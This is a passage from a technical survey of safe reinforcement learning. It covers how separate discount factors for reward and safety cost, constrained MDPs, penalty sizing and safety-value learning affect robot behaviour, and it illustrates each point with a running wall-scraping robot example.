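Combining discounted reward with a long-run average causes similar trouble. In *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, randomised stationary policies can beat deterministic ones, and time-dependent policies can beat both. *Mixed Criteria*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, adds that such a combination may have no optimal policy. A designer who averages harm, as Georgiev and colleagues do, but still discounts reward could run into these problems.

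### A limit on harm instead of a weight

Safe reinforcement learning usually sets a limit on expected harm and lets the algorithm find the weight on harm. Under a limit, even a problem with one discount factor may require the agent to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits there is an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The best policy also depends on where the agent starts. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the agent builds up safety credit in one state and uses it up by leaving the other, so the best probability of leaving the second state depends on how often the agent starts in each.

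*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) proves that, with several discount factors, if any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy randomises only before a certain step and is stationary and deterministic afterwards. Randomisation adds at most as many actions as there are limits. In *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999), Feinberg and Shwartz later gave a practical algorithm for the case closest to safe reinforcement learning, where one discounted cost is minimised subject to a limit on another with a different discount factor.

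The robot example illustrates such a policy. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.9 as before, we now replace the weight w with a limit of 1 on the discounted number of scrapes. Late scrapes count little toward this limit, while late reward keeps most of its value. The best plan therefore avoids the shortcut at steps 0 to 20, takes it with probability 0.14 at step 21, and takes it at every step from 22 on. This plan earns 80.3, while the best stationary policy, which takes the shortcut with probability 0.1 at every step, earns 10.

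Both policies meet the limit exactly, but over 1,000 steps the stationary policy scrapes the wall about 100 times and the optimal plan about 978 times. At step 22, the optimal plan's discounted future harm is 10, ten times the limit. When the safety horizon is shorter than the task horizon, meeting a discounted limit at step 0 is weak evidence of how the agent will behave later.

### Plans that the agent abandons

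So far the robot has made one plan at step 0 and kept to it. Suppose instead that it replans at every step, counting the current step as step 0 each time. With γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.9 and w = 10, it compares a reward of 1 with a weighted harm of 10, takes the ordinary route and plans to start taking the shortcut in 25 steps. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it never takes the shortcut. With the two discount factors swapped and w = 0.1, it compares a reward of 1 with a weighted harm of 0.1, takes the shortcut and plans to stop in 25 steps. It also repeats this comparison at every step, so it never stops taking the shortcut.

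| | γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.9, w = 10 | γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.99, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made at step 0 | Safe for steps 0–24, then risky | Risky for steps 0–24, then safe |
| Value of the plan at step 0 | 70.6 | 7.1 |
| Robot that replans at every step | Always safe | Always risky |
| Value of its behaviour at step 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is called time inconsistency. A plan that is best when the agent makes it is no longer best when its later steps are due. If the agent keeps to its original plan, the objective with the longer horizon determines its late behaviour. If it replans, it makes the same trade-off each time, as the robot did when it kept putting off its brake repair.

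When harm has the longer horizon, a fixed plan therefore ends with cautious behaviour, but an agent that replans may never become cautious. With the swapped settings, the replanning agent's discounted harm is 100 scrapes instead of the 22 in its original plan. With a shorter safety horizon, replanning instead keeps the robot in this example from ever becoming reckless.

The example leaves out the main advantage of a long safety horizon, because each scrape happens as soon as the robot takes the shortcut. When harm comes later, as in the braking example, an agent that replans still benefits from looking further ahead.

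### Putting the clock in the state

The most direct remedy is to include time in the state. Carmon replaces each state x with a pair (x, n), where n is the number of steps so far. He discounts everything by the larger of the two factors and multiplies the quantity that has the smaller factor by (smaller factor/larger factor)^n, which preserves its original discounting. The result is an ordinary problem with one discount factor, so standard theory applies, and an agent that replans at step n arrives at the rest of its original plan.

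The agent now has to learn what to do in each state at each time, at least up to step N. The designer also has to decide which moment counts as step 0. For a delivery robot this could be when it leaves the depot, but a robot that patrols a building for months has no natural starting point. If a reboot resets the clock, the robot with the swapped settings scrapes the wall for another 25 steps after every reboot. When γ_c is the lower factor, the clock also makes the agent carry out the reckless part of a plan, which it would have put off for ever if it had kept replanning.

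### Putting the safety budget in the state

Sootla and colleagues add the remaining safety budget to the state instead. The budget grows while the agent incurs no cost, but the rule for updating it is the same at every step, so the agent doesn't need to track the time. If the budget falls below zero, the agent incurs a very large penalty. The safety discount factor then affects only how the budget changes, and γ_r is the only discount factor left in the objective. They prove that this problem satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the best value of a state in terms of the best values of the states that follow. An optimal policy therefore needs only the state and the remaining budget as inputs.

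This stops the robot from abandoning its plan. Let γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.99 and the budget be 10. If the robot takes the shortcut at steps 0 to 9, it has a budget of 0.48 at step 10. Another scrape requires a budget of 1, so the robot has to wait 73 steps before its budget allows one, however often it replans.

A budget doesn't correct a safety horizon that is too short. With γ_c = 0.9 and an initial budget of 1, a robot that avoids the shortcut for 22 steps has its budget grow to 10.2. That is enough to scrape the wall at every step from then on, so the robot can still become reckless later, as it does under the optimal plan.

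The method also replaces limits on average harm with a budget that has to hold in every run, so a designer can't easily allow a small probability of an accident. Suppose an accident costs 1 and the budget is 0.5. At first the agent isn't allowed to take any chance of an accident. With γ_c = 0.9, its budget exceeds 1 after seven steps without cost, and it is then allowed to cause an accident with certainty. In practice, the large but finite penalty only approximates the strict rule.

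### Imposing the limit again after every history

An agent can meet a cost limit at step 0 and still plan to exceed it later. To prevent this, *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected discounted future cost to stay within a limit after every sequence of states and actions that the policy could produce. The limit may depend on the current state.

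For the robot with γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.9 and a limit of 1, this rules out postponing the scrapes. Its best policy is to take the shortcut with probability 0.1 at every step. Its reward falls from 80.3 to 10, but the limit is as strict at step 1,000 as at step 0.

In general, the best policy under this requirement has to depend on the agent's history. In Gan and Mandal's example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a third, where it can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 in one of the starting states and 1 everywhere else. A stationary policy can't depend on the starting state, so it must never take the action and earns no reward. A policy that depends on the starting state can take the action in half of the runs, for an expected reward of γ/2. Letting the policy depend only on the current state and time doesn't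 help, because the agent reaches the third state at the same time in both cases.

Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard. The problem becomes easier if the policy can use the whole history. Their algorithm computes, for each state, every pair of future reward and future cost that the agent can achieve within the limits. The agent uses one such pair as its target, chooses an action to match it, and updates the target after each step, so it doesn't need to store the full history. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and gets within any chosen error of the best reward and the limits.

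They use a single discount factor for reward and cost. The method seems to extend to two, since each number in the pair could shrink at its own rate, but they don't prove this. The agent would also have to keep to its target. With γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.99 and a limit of 10, a robot that discarded its target and solved the problem again at every step would always take the shortcut, and its discounted harm would be 100.

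### Searching only among simple policies

A designer can also settle for the best policy that depends on neither the time nor the history. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, do this for problems with several rewards, costs and discount factors. They restrict the search to stationary deterministic policies and formulate it as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They describe their method as the first computationally feasible algorithm for finding such policies.

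The resulting policy is easy to store, run and inspect, but it can be much worse than the optimum. The robot has only two stationary deterministic policies, always taking the shortcut and never taking it. With a limit of 1 and γ_c = 0.9, always taking it breaks the limit, and never taking it earns nothing. Finding the best stationary deterministic policy can also be slow in large problems. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that the search is NP-hard by showing that it includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once.

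*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) avoids much of this difficulty by using harm only to decide which actions are allowed. The method starts from a reference policy whose discounted cost is acceptable from every state. It allows an action if taking it once and then following the reference policy gives a discounted cost no higher than following the reference policy throughout. Any policy that uses only allowed actions then has a discounted cost no higher than the reference policy's from every state. Maximising reward over the allowed actions is an ordinary problem with one discount factor and a stationary solution.

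A safety filter that scores actions with a fixed critic and a fixed threshold has the same advantage. Its two discount factors are never combined in one objective, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan as time passes. But the set of allowed actions may be too small. Chang's first solution gives only a lower bound on the best achievable reward. He improves it by repeating the procedure with any unused part of the cost limit, but the result may still fall short of the best policy.

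### General discount functions and attitudes to risk

Two discount factors are a special case of discounting at a rate that changes over time. Psychologists describe human impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + t). One step of delay halves the value of an immediate reward but hardly affects a distant one. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but still prefer to wait the extra day when both are a year away.

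Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, combine general discount functions with risk measures, which score a whole distribution of outcomes instead of only its average. They illustrate this on a grid with six goals at different distances, some with safe payoffs and some with gambles. Each of the six combinations of three risk attitudes and two discount functions has a different best goal. Replacing exponential with hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer goal and both risk-averse agents a farther one. A designer therefore can't predict the effect of a discount function without knowing how the agent treats risk.

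Moghimi and colleagues' agent tracks the time and the discounted reward it has collected. For hyperbolic discounting, it learns values for several ordinary discount factors and adds them up with weights that change over time. The weight gradually shifts to the longest horizon, as in the robot's fixed plan. An earlier method used the same weights at every step. Moghimi and colleagues object that the earlier method's stationary policy pursues an objective that resets at each step, so it may not be optimal for any fixed goal.

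Their agent outscored a version with fixed weights in 39 of 50 Atari video games, with a median improvement of 18%. It also did considerably better than a version that also knew the time but used the inconsistent objective, so knowing the time doesn't fully explain the gain. They trained each agent only three times per game. The experiment shows that time inconsistency can make a learning agent worse at its task, but it doesn't show that removing the inconsistency makes the agent safer, because the scores measure reward rather than harm.

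With general discount functions, optimal behaviour may depend on the time step forever. Carmon and Shwartz take an exponential discount function and double its weight at every sixth step. Their agent repeatedly chooses between a two-step loop with a reward of 3 and a four-step loop with a reward of 4. It does best by taking the long loop whenever the weight is doubled and the short loop otherwise, so it must always keep track of the time. The gain in their example is tiny, 8.19 compared with 8.17 for always taking the long loop.

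### What Lagrangian methods learn

Most safe reinforcement learning uses none of these remedies. A typical Lagrangian method, such as Honari and colleagues' Meta SAC-Lag, trains a policy to maximise Q_r − ν·Q_c using only the current state. At any moment in training, the weight ν is the same for every step of an episode. The method omits the factor (γ_c/γ_r)^t that a plan made at step 0 would include, so the trained agent behaves like the robot that replans at every step.

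Sootla and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether a policy of this form can be optimal under a constraint. They argue that, intuitively, the agent's actions should depend on how much of its safety budget is left, but under such a policy they don't.

With γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.9 and a limit of 1, ν stays near 1, where the two routes appear equally good. A policy that can randomise may end up taking the shortcut with probability 0.1, while a deterministic one can keep switching between routes, which is a form of the oscillation Geibel and Wysotzki warned about. The randomised policy earns 10, compared with 80.3 for the optimal plan, because it ignores elapsed time, but this also keeps the robot from acting recklessly late in the task. The same policy would be the choice under Gan and Mandal's stricter requirement.

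The mismatch is more serious if the designer fixes the weight on harm in advance. With a weight of 5, always taking the shortcut is worth 100 − 5 × 10 = 50 counted from step 0, so it is the best stationary policy. But a learner that compares Q-values in the current state finds a gain of 1 and a weighted harm of 5, so it never takes the shortcut. An exact policy gradient for the total from step 0 would weight step t by γ_r^t for reward and γ_c^t for harm. Practical implementations usually omit these weights. Zhang and colleagues studied this inconsistency for reward alone. With two discount factors, the omission also changes how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a unit of harm.

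## Adjusting cost limits and penalties to the safety horizon

How strict a limit on discounted cost is depends on the discount factor, γ_c. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step for 1,000 steps has a discounted total of 10 with γ_c = 0.9, 100 with γ_c = 0.99 and 632 with γ_c = 0.999. A limit of 10 permits that cost at every step with γ_c = 0.9, at about one step in ten with 0.99, and at about one step in 63 with 0.999. A designer who lengthens the safety horizon by raising γ_c but leaves the limit at 10 also makes the safety requirement far stricter.

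### Converting a harm rate into a limit

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, start from a requirement that doesn't mention discounting: the robot may take a dangerous action in at most 10% of its steps. If dangerous actions are equally likely at every step, step t adds rate·γ_c^t to the expected discounted cost. Adding this up over an episode of N steps gives the limit

d = rate · (1 − γ_c^N) / (1 − γ_c)

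For a rate of 0.1 and N = 1,000, the limit is 1 with γ_c = 0.9, 10 with 0.99 and 63 with 0.999. Without discounting it would be 100, the number of dangerous steps the rate allows. In long episodes γ_c^N is almost zero, so Ma and colleagues shorten the formula to rate/(1−γ_c), which is accurate for their γ_c of 0.99. With 0.999 the short form gives 100 instead of 63, which would permit a rate of nearly 0.16 instead of 0.1.

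The conversion misleads when harm comes early or late. The table applies the three limits to robots with different habits.

| Dangerous steps | Actual rate | Discounted cost, γ_c = 0.9 (limit 1) | γ_c = 0.99 (limit 10) | γ_c = 0.999 (limit 63.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any step, with probability 0.1 | 10% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 63.2 |
| The first 50 | 5% | 9.9 | 39.5 | 48.8 |
| The last 300 | 30% | below 0.001 | 0.08 | 129 |

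A robot whose brakes overheat after 700 steps and that is dangerous from then on incurs cost at three times the permitted rate, but with γ_c = 0.99 its discounted cost is less than a hundredth of the limit. A robot that is unsteady only during its first 50 steps is well within the permitted rate, but it exceeds the limit at both of the lower discount factors.

If all the danger comes at the end of the episode, the converted limits permit 978, 770 and 158 dangerous steps instead of 100. The first figure comes from the wall-scraping example, which used γ_c = 0.9 and a limit of 1, the same limit the formula gives for a 10% rate. A longer safety horizon makes the conversion less sensitive to when the danger occurs, but only γ_c = 1 removes that sensitivity.

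Ma and colleagues trained with the converted limit and then measured the actual rate, which is the right way to check the conversion. On two simulated navigation tasks, their method had average rates of 6.4% and 6.1%, and the rate exceeded 10% in 3 and 8 of 100 test episodes. With three standard methods, it exceeded 10% in 47 to 77 episodes, although those methods also earned more reward. Ma and colleagues' method differs mainly in applying the limit to every starting state instead of to the average. They used only one safety discount factor, so the results don't show how well the conversion works at others.

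### Limits on the probability of any harm

A designer usually wants to limit the probability that a collision or a fall happens at all during an episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this limit a joint chance constraint and reports that most methods approximate it because solving it directly is hard.

Discounted risk is the probability of harm before a random stopping time, rather than within a fixed period. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) rewrites it as a weighted average of the probabilities of harm within fixed periods of different lengths. With a discount factor of γ_c = 0.9, periods of 30 steps or more have only 4% of the weight.

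Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how far a discounted limit can miss the intended probability. Their constraint amounts to dividing the permitted probability δ evenly over the N steps of an episode and converting the resulting rate, δ/N, with the formula above. The true probability of any harm can then be as high as δ·κ, where

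κ = (1 − γ_c^N) / (N · (1 − γ_c) · γ_c^(N−1))

Their humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes, so N is 500. If δ is 1%, the true probability can reach 1.3% with γ_c = 0.999 and 30% with γ_c = 0.99. With γ_c = 0.9, the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A robot that risks a fall only at its last step can reach the 1.3% and the 30%, so these two figures are not just artefacts of the proof.

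Dividing the limit by κ restores the guarantee and gives a new limit on expected discounted cost of δ·γ_c^(N−1). The guarantee holds whenever harm occurs in the episode, because no step has a weight below γ_c^(N−1). But the new limit is very strict about early harm. With γ_c = 0.99 and δ = 1%, the probability of a fall at the first step can be at most 0.0066%, about 150 times less than the designer was willing to accept. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) similarly tightens the limit by a margin that preserves the required safety up to a chosen time.

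Mestres and colleagues still trained with a discount factor below 1, because it worked better in practice. When they constrained the probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because a signal that only records whether an episode contained any harm is too sparse. The safety they achieved also exceeded their guarantees, so the worst case may be rare in tasks like theirs.

### A lemma from medical treatment

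Yan, Shen and colleagues argue in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) that a discounted limit can be conservative without any tightening if γ_c is close enough to 1. They learn sepsis treatments from the records of 18,923 intensive-care stays, with no experiments on patients. Their cost is 1 whenever the records don't cover the combination of patient state and treatment, so it marks situations where the learned model is unreliable. Separate constraints deal with physical danger such as low blood oxygen.

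According to their lemma, every permitted probability β has a threshold discount factor below 1 and a threshold number of steps. If the discount factor is above the first threshold, the period H is shorter than the second, and the expected discounted cost over the whole future is at most β, then the probability of any violation up to step H is below β.

The proof starts from the fact that the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations. Compared with the expected number up to step H, the discounted cost gives too little weight to violations before H and also counts violations after H. If γ_c is near 1 and H is short, the later violations more than make up for the missing weight, so a limit on the discounted cost is conservative. When violations are equally likely at every step, this only requires an effective horizon of at least H steps. The patient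 records cover up to 72 hours in four-hour intervals, or 18 steps, for which a γ_c of about 0.944 would be enough.

The argument fails if no violations happen after H, because then no later costs make up for the discounting. Suppose a treatment plan can leave the range of the records only at step 18. With β = 5%, the limit allows this with a probability of up to 6% at γ_c = 0.99 and up to 33% at γ_c = 0.9. The allowed probability exceeds β for any discount factor below 1. Yan and colleagues' proof assumes that some cost arises later. A limit of β·γ_c^H would avoid this assumption, for the same reason as in Mestres and colleagues' correction.

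The required discount factor also depends on the policy. To get one value that works for all policies, Yan and colleagues assume that the set of possible policies is compact, which roughly means bounded and containing its boundary. Without that assumption, the required values could get arbitrarily close to 1.

The weakest step is applying results from the learned model to real patients. Yan and colleagues justify it with what they call a heuristic argument, that the model's errors should be small over a short period and close to the recorded data. If the model underestimates how often patients drift outside that data, a policy that meets the limit in the model can still exceed it in the hospital.

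Moving γ_c very close to 1 can make a cost limit reject policies whose risk over a short horizon is below that limit. If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation at every step, its probability of any violation in 18 steps is 1.8%. Its discounted cost at γ_c = 0.99 is 0.1, so a limit of 0.05 (5%) would reject it.

### Harm as a penalty in the task reward

Many designers subtract a penalty from the task reward when harm occurs, instead of using a separate safety critic. The task's discount factor, γ_r, then applies to the harm as well. If the task horizon is short, the designer can only compensate with a larger penalty.

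Thomas and colleagues calculate how large it has to be. In their model, harm follows within H* steps once it has become unavoidable, and from then on the agent receives −C at every step forever. An agent that takes an unsafe action earns at most r_max per step for H* steps and then pays C per step. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min per step. With discounting, the safe action is always better if

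C > (r_max − r_min) / γ_r^H* − r_max

The penalty therefore grows in proportion to 1/γ_r^H*, apart from the constant at the end.

| Steps until harm | 1/γ^H for γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.6 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 194 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 37,649 | 2.73 | 1.11 |

With rewards between 0 and 1 and harm after 30 steps, the penalty C has to exceed 22.6 at γ_r = 0.9 but only 0.35 at γ_r = 0.99. The agent incurs C at every step from the harm onward, so these thresholds are equivalent to single penalties of about 226 and 35. As γ_r approaches 1, the equivalent single penalty falls to 30, the most the agent could earn in the 30 steps before the harm.

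In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used γ_r = 0.99 and looked ten steps ahead, where the factor is only 1.11. Larger values of C reduced accidents during training but slowed learning.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give a more general result for a single penalty p at the moment of failure. They call a value function safe if every policy that is optimal under it avoids failure wherever that is possible, and also earns as much reward as any safe policy can. They prove that any penalty above a finite value p* produces such a function, provided that unavoidable failures happen within a fixed time T. For an agent that acts in discrete steps,

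p* = [R · (1 − γ_r^(T+1))/(1 − γ_r) + G/γ_r − V_min] / γ_r^T

R is the highest reward per step once failure is unavoidable, so the first term is the most the agent can collect on the way to failure. G is the highest reward for an action that makes failure unavoidable minus the lowest reward for a safe action. V_min is the lowest value of any state from which the agent can still stay safe, assuming it does. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may be enough.

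Dividing by γ_r^T produces the same exponential growth that Thomas and colleagues found. The other terms show why a longer horizon doesn't always reduce the penalty. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, up to five seconds away. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 unit per second during a one-second fall and then breaks. The penalty for breaking has to exceed 59 with a horizon of 0.2 seconds, but 4.2 is enough with a horizon of 1.5 seconds. With a very long horizon, the required penalty rises again, to 6, because the robot accounts for all the reward it would lose on the way to the far end and so has more reason to drive off the near edge.

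The required penalty depends just as much on the choice of reward. Massiani and colleagues also simulate a satellite with γ_r = 0.6. If it earns reward only for reaching a stable orbit, any positive penalty makes it safe. If it earns reward for being at roughly the right distance at any speed, it needs a penalty of 111, because it can collect reward in states from which it will inevitably crash or drift away.

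In theory, a designer can avoid all these calculations by choosing a very large penalty, since anything above p* works. Massiani and colleagues warn that this can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. Mestres and colleagues found that when a humanoid robot learned to squat, an ordinary algorithm with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe and successful as their own method, but they saw no way to choose the penalty's weight in advance. When they increased the penalties for a drone that had to avoid obstacles, training became unstable.

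Both proofs assume that each action has only one possible outcome and that the agent can avoid harm completely. Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty can't replace a limit that permits some risk. In their example, the best policy under the limit takes a risky action with probability 0.1. With a penalty instead, the agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the agent is indifferent, so it may take the action with any probability, including an unsafe one.

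When outcomes are uncertain, a larger penalty is also a poor replacement for a longer horizon. It scales all harm equally, so it doesn't increase the weight of late harm relative to early harm as a longer horizon does. With γ_r = 0.9, a 4.7% chance of harm at the next step counts as much as certain harm 30 steps away, whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty until the agent avoids the distant harm therefore also makes it avoid very small immediate risks. A separate safety critic with γ_c = 0.99 gives certain harm 30 steps away the same weight as a 75% chance of harm at the next step.

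### Comparing two safety discount factors fairly

Changing γ_c while keeping the same numerical limit changes both the safety horizon and how strict the requirement is. If the agent becomes safer with a higher γ_c, the reason may be the longer horizon or just the stricter requirement. Lowering the limit at the old γ_c would also make the requirement stricter, without changing the horizon.

Converting the limit helps, but no conversion is right for every kind of harm. In the braking example, the filter has to block harm that is certain to occur within 50 steps, which requires a risk threshold just below 0.005 with γ_c = 0.9 and just below 0.605 with γ_c = 0.99. Both filters then block this harm, but the one with γ_c = 0.9 also blocks a 1% chance of harm at the next step, while the one with γ_c = 0.99 allows a 50% chance. A better experiment is to test a range of limits for each γ_c and compare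 the rewards at equal levels of actual harm.

The experimenter has to measure that harm the same way for every agent, without discounting. They can use the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps, or the number of dangerous steps if the harm recurs. The critics' predictions are unsuitable because a higher γ_c raises the predicted risk even when behaviour stays the same.

Some risk measures need a different conversion. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) limits the average discounted cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which makes the agent more careful about unusually bad runs. If costs occur independently with probability 0.1 per step, raising γ_c from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the average by 10 but the standard deviation only by about 3. For a multiple of 1.27, the limit should then rise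 by a factor of 6.8, and raising it by a factor of 10 would loosen the requirement.

Kim and colleagues also use one discount factor for the reward and all the costs. Changing it would alter the task as well as the safety horizon, so an experiment about γ_c has to keep γ_r fixed, along with the reward, any penalties in it, the amount of training data and the policy that the critic assumes will act next. The safety horizon in seconds also depends on the length of a time step. A γ_c of 0.99 corresponds to two seconds for Mestres and colleagues' humanoid robot but one second for their drone, which makes 100 decisions a second.

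Each discount factor in a comparison should also get the same amount of tuning. To compare their method with several others, Thomas and colleagues chose γ_c from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the threshold from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They tuned the two together for Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues' method), then used the same pair for the other methods with a safety critic. Tuning them together makes sense because the effect of each depends on the other. But a pair that suits one method may put another at a disadvantage, and a threshold tuned for one γ_c may likewise put other values of γ_c at a disadvantage.

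## Learning a safety value that reaches far into the future

A designer can choose a long safety horizon only if a critic can learn values over it. The example of the robot that stands still showed that an undiscounted equation can have false solutions as well as the true one, and a learner can settle on any of them. Most remedies bring back some form of discounting and try to limit its harmful effects.

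### False solutions without discounting

So far, a state has been either harmful or harmless. Much of the research on long-range safety uses a graded signal ℓ instead, which is positive if the state violates the safety limit and negative if it doesn't. For a walking robot, ℓ might rise from −1 when the robot is upright to 0 when it tilts by 45 degrees. The safety value V of a state is the highest ℓ that will ever occur if the policy continues from there. V is positive if the robot will violate the limit, and a negative V shows how close it will get.

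The worst moment of the future is either now or later, so V satisfies

V = max(ℓ, V′)

where V′ is the value of the next state. This is the undiscounted safety Bellman equation.

Suppose a robot moves back and forth forever between state A, where ℓ = −1, and state B, where ℓ = −0.5. The true value is −0.5 in both states, but any larger number assigned to both also satisfies the equation. For example, 3 works because max(−1, 3) and max(−0.5, 3) are both 3. A critic that has converged to 3 predicts a serious violation that never happens, and further training on this equation won't correct it.

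The update is not a contraction, because it doesn't always bring two different estimates closer together. If they differ by 1 at the next state and both are above ℓ, they still differ by 1 after the update.

For a fixed policy without randomness, every false solution is too high. A solution can't be lower than the current ℓ or the next state's value, so it is at least as high as every ℓ that lies ahead. A learner that starts with very low values and updates them exactly therefore finds the true solution. If both states start at −5, the first round of updates gives −1 and −0.5, and the second gives −0.5 for both. But if a neural network overestimates a state's value, the error spreads back to every state that leads there, and in a loop it sustains itself.

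### A limit on what data can show

Better algorithms can't remove every obstacle to learning undiscounted risk. Suppose one machine never fails and another has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step. The undiscounted risk is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, yet the second has a 99% chance of completing a 10,000-step test without failing. A longer test would distinguish these two machines, but a test of any fixed length will probably miss a low enough failure rate.

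Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) proved that, for safety objectives over an infinite horizon, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment after a fixed number of samples.

A designer can restore a guarantee by settling for a finite period or a discounted risk, or by making additional assumptions. Over 1,000 steps, the second machine's risk is only 0.1%, and with γ_c = 0.99 its discounted risk is 0.01%, so confusing it with the first machine causes only a small error. If an engineer knows that any failure rate above zero is at least 1 in 10,000, then a machine that can fail has at most a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 steps. In a finite problem without randomness, a single trial of each action in each state shows what that action will always do. Several of the methods below assume no randomness.

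### Discounting the safety equation

The standard remedy comes from Fisac and colleagues (2019). In the notation used here, their discounted safety equation is

V = (1 − γ_c) · ℓ + γ_c · max(ℓ, V′)

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a version of this update for noisy environments is a contraction. Each update shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates to at most γ_c times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. Li and colleagues prove the same for the discounted probability of staying safe.

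In the two-state loop with γ_c = 0.9, the false value of 3 falls to 2.6 in A and 2.65 in B after one round, and keeps falling toward the unique solution of −0.55 in A and −0.5 in B. With γ_c = 0.99, the solution in A is −0.505, closer to the true value of −0.5.

The discounted value is too low rather than too high, so it errs on the side of danger. Suppose ℓ stays at −m for N steps and then rises to v, where a violation ends the episode. Applying the equation backwards from the violation gives

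V = −m + (m + v) · γ_c^N

With m = v = 1, this is positive only if the violation is at most 6 steps away for γ_c = 0.9, or 68 steps for γ_c = 0.99. These steps hold half of the total weight. For a slight violation (v = 0.1), the limit for γ_c = 0.99 drops to 9 steps, because the current comfortable state outweighs the small violation later.

Discounting a graded signal can change the sign of the value, so even an exact critic with a threshold of zero may classify a doomed state as safe. Discounted risk differs because it stays above zero however late the harm comes.

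Fisac and colleagues therefore start training with a low γ_c, which makes learning fast and stable, and raise it towards 1 to make the final result more accurate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *λ-Reachability* that a single number then controls both stability and accuracy. In the worst case, reducing an initial error to 1% of its size takes 44 rounds of updates with γ_c = 0.9, about 460 with 0.99 and about 46,000 with 0.9999.

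Rao and colleagues' own method uses one discount factor for both the safety value and the task value, and they interpret this factor as the probability that the episode continues. The method learns a joint value in which the safety value is an upper limit on the task value. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the safety value more accurate therefore also lengthens the task horizon.

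The joint method also has its own convergence problem, because the safety value depends on the policy, and a small change in the joint value can switch the policy abruptly. Rao and colleagues address this by updating the safety value on a faster schedule than the joint value.

### Keeping γ_c at 1 with yes-or-no values

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep γ_c = 1 and accept that the equation has several solutions. They return to a yes-or-no signal, i, which is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Their critic b(s, a) is 1 if action a in state s makes failure unavoidable and 0 if some later choice of actions avoids it forever:

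b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min b(s′, a′)

The minimum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The equation assumes that each action has one definite outcome and that there are finitely many actions.

Castellano and colleagues prove that the only useless solution is the one that labels every action unsafe. Every other solution identifies a region in which the agent can stay safe forever by avoiding the actions labelled 1. If b(s, a) is 0, then s is not a failure state and the next state has an action that is also labelled 0. The same applies to that action, so the agent always has another safe move.

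A solution can still be too cautious. If a robot could stay safe in either of two separate rooms, one solution would label both rooms safe and another only the first. Castellano and colleagues prove that the robot can never get from a state labelled unsafe into the region labelled safe, so both solutions must also label safe any state from which the robot could walk into the first room.

To avoid the useless solution, their algorithm starts with examples that the designer knows to be safe. It collects experience using only actions that the critic currently labels safe, and uses the right-hand side of the equation to find unsafe examples. A neural network trains on both sets until it reproduces every label. The algorithm then recalculates the labels with the updated network and repeats the process until the labels no longer conflict with the network's predictions.

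They tested this on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The known safe examples came from a small area around the upright position. Over 10,000 training episodes, the binary method caused far fewer failures than Fisac and colleagues' discounted critic with γ_c = 0.9999. After training, the binary method was almost perfectly safe at its fixed threshold of one half. The discounted critic was fully safe only with strict thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

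This result provides little evidence about the safety horizon, because the episodes lasted at most 200 steps and γ_c = 0.9999 gives an effective horizon of 10,000 steps. Late failures therefore kept nearly all their weight under both methods. The binary method also had safe examples to learn from and treated the problem as classification, and either difference could explain its advantage.

The proof applies to exact solutions, but the network satisfies the equation only on the recorded data. The all-or-nothing definition is also hard to use in a noisy environment, where every action may carry a tiny chance of failure and so count as unsafe.

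### Discounting in continuous time

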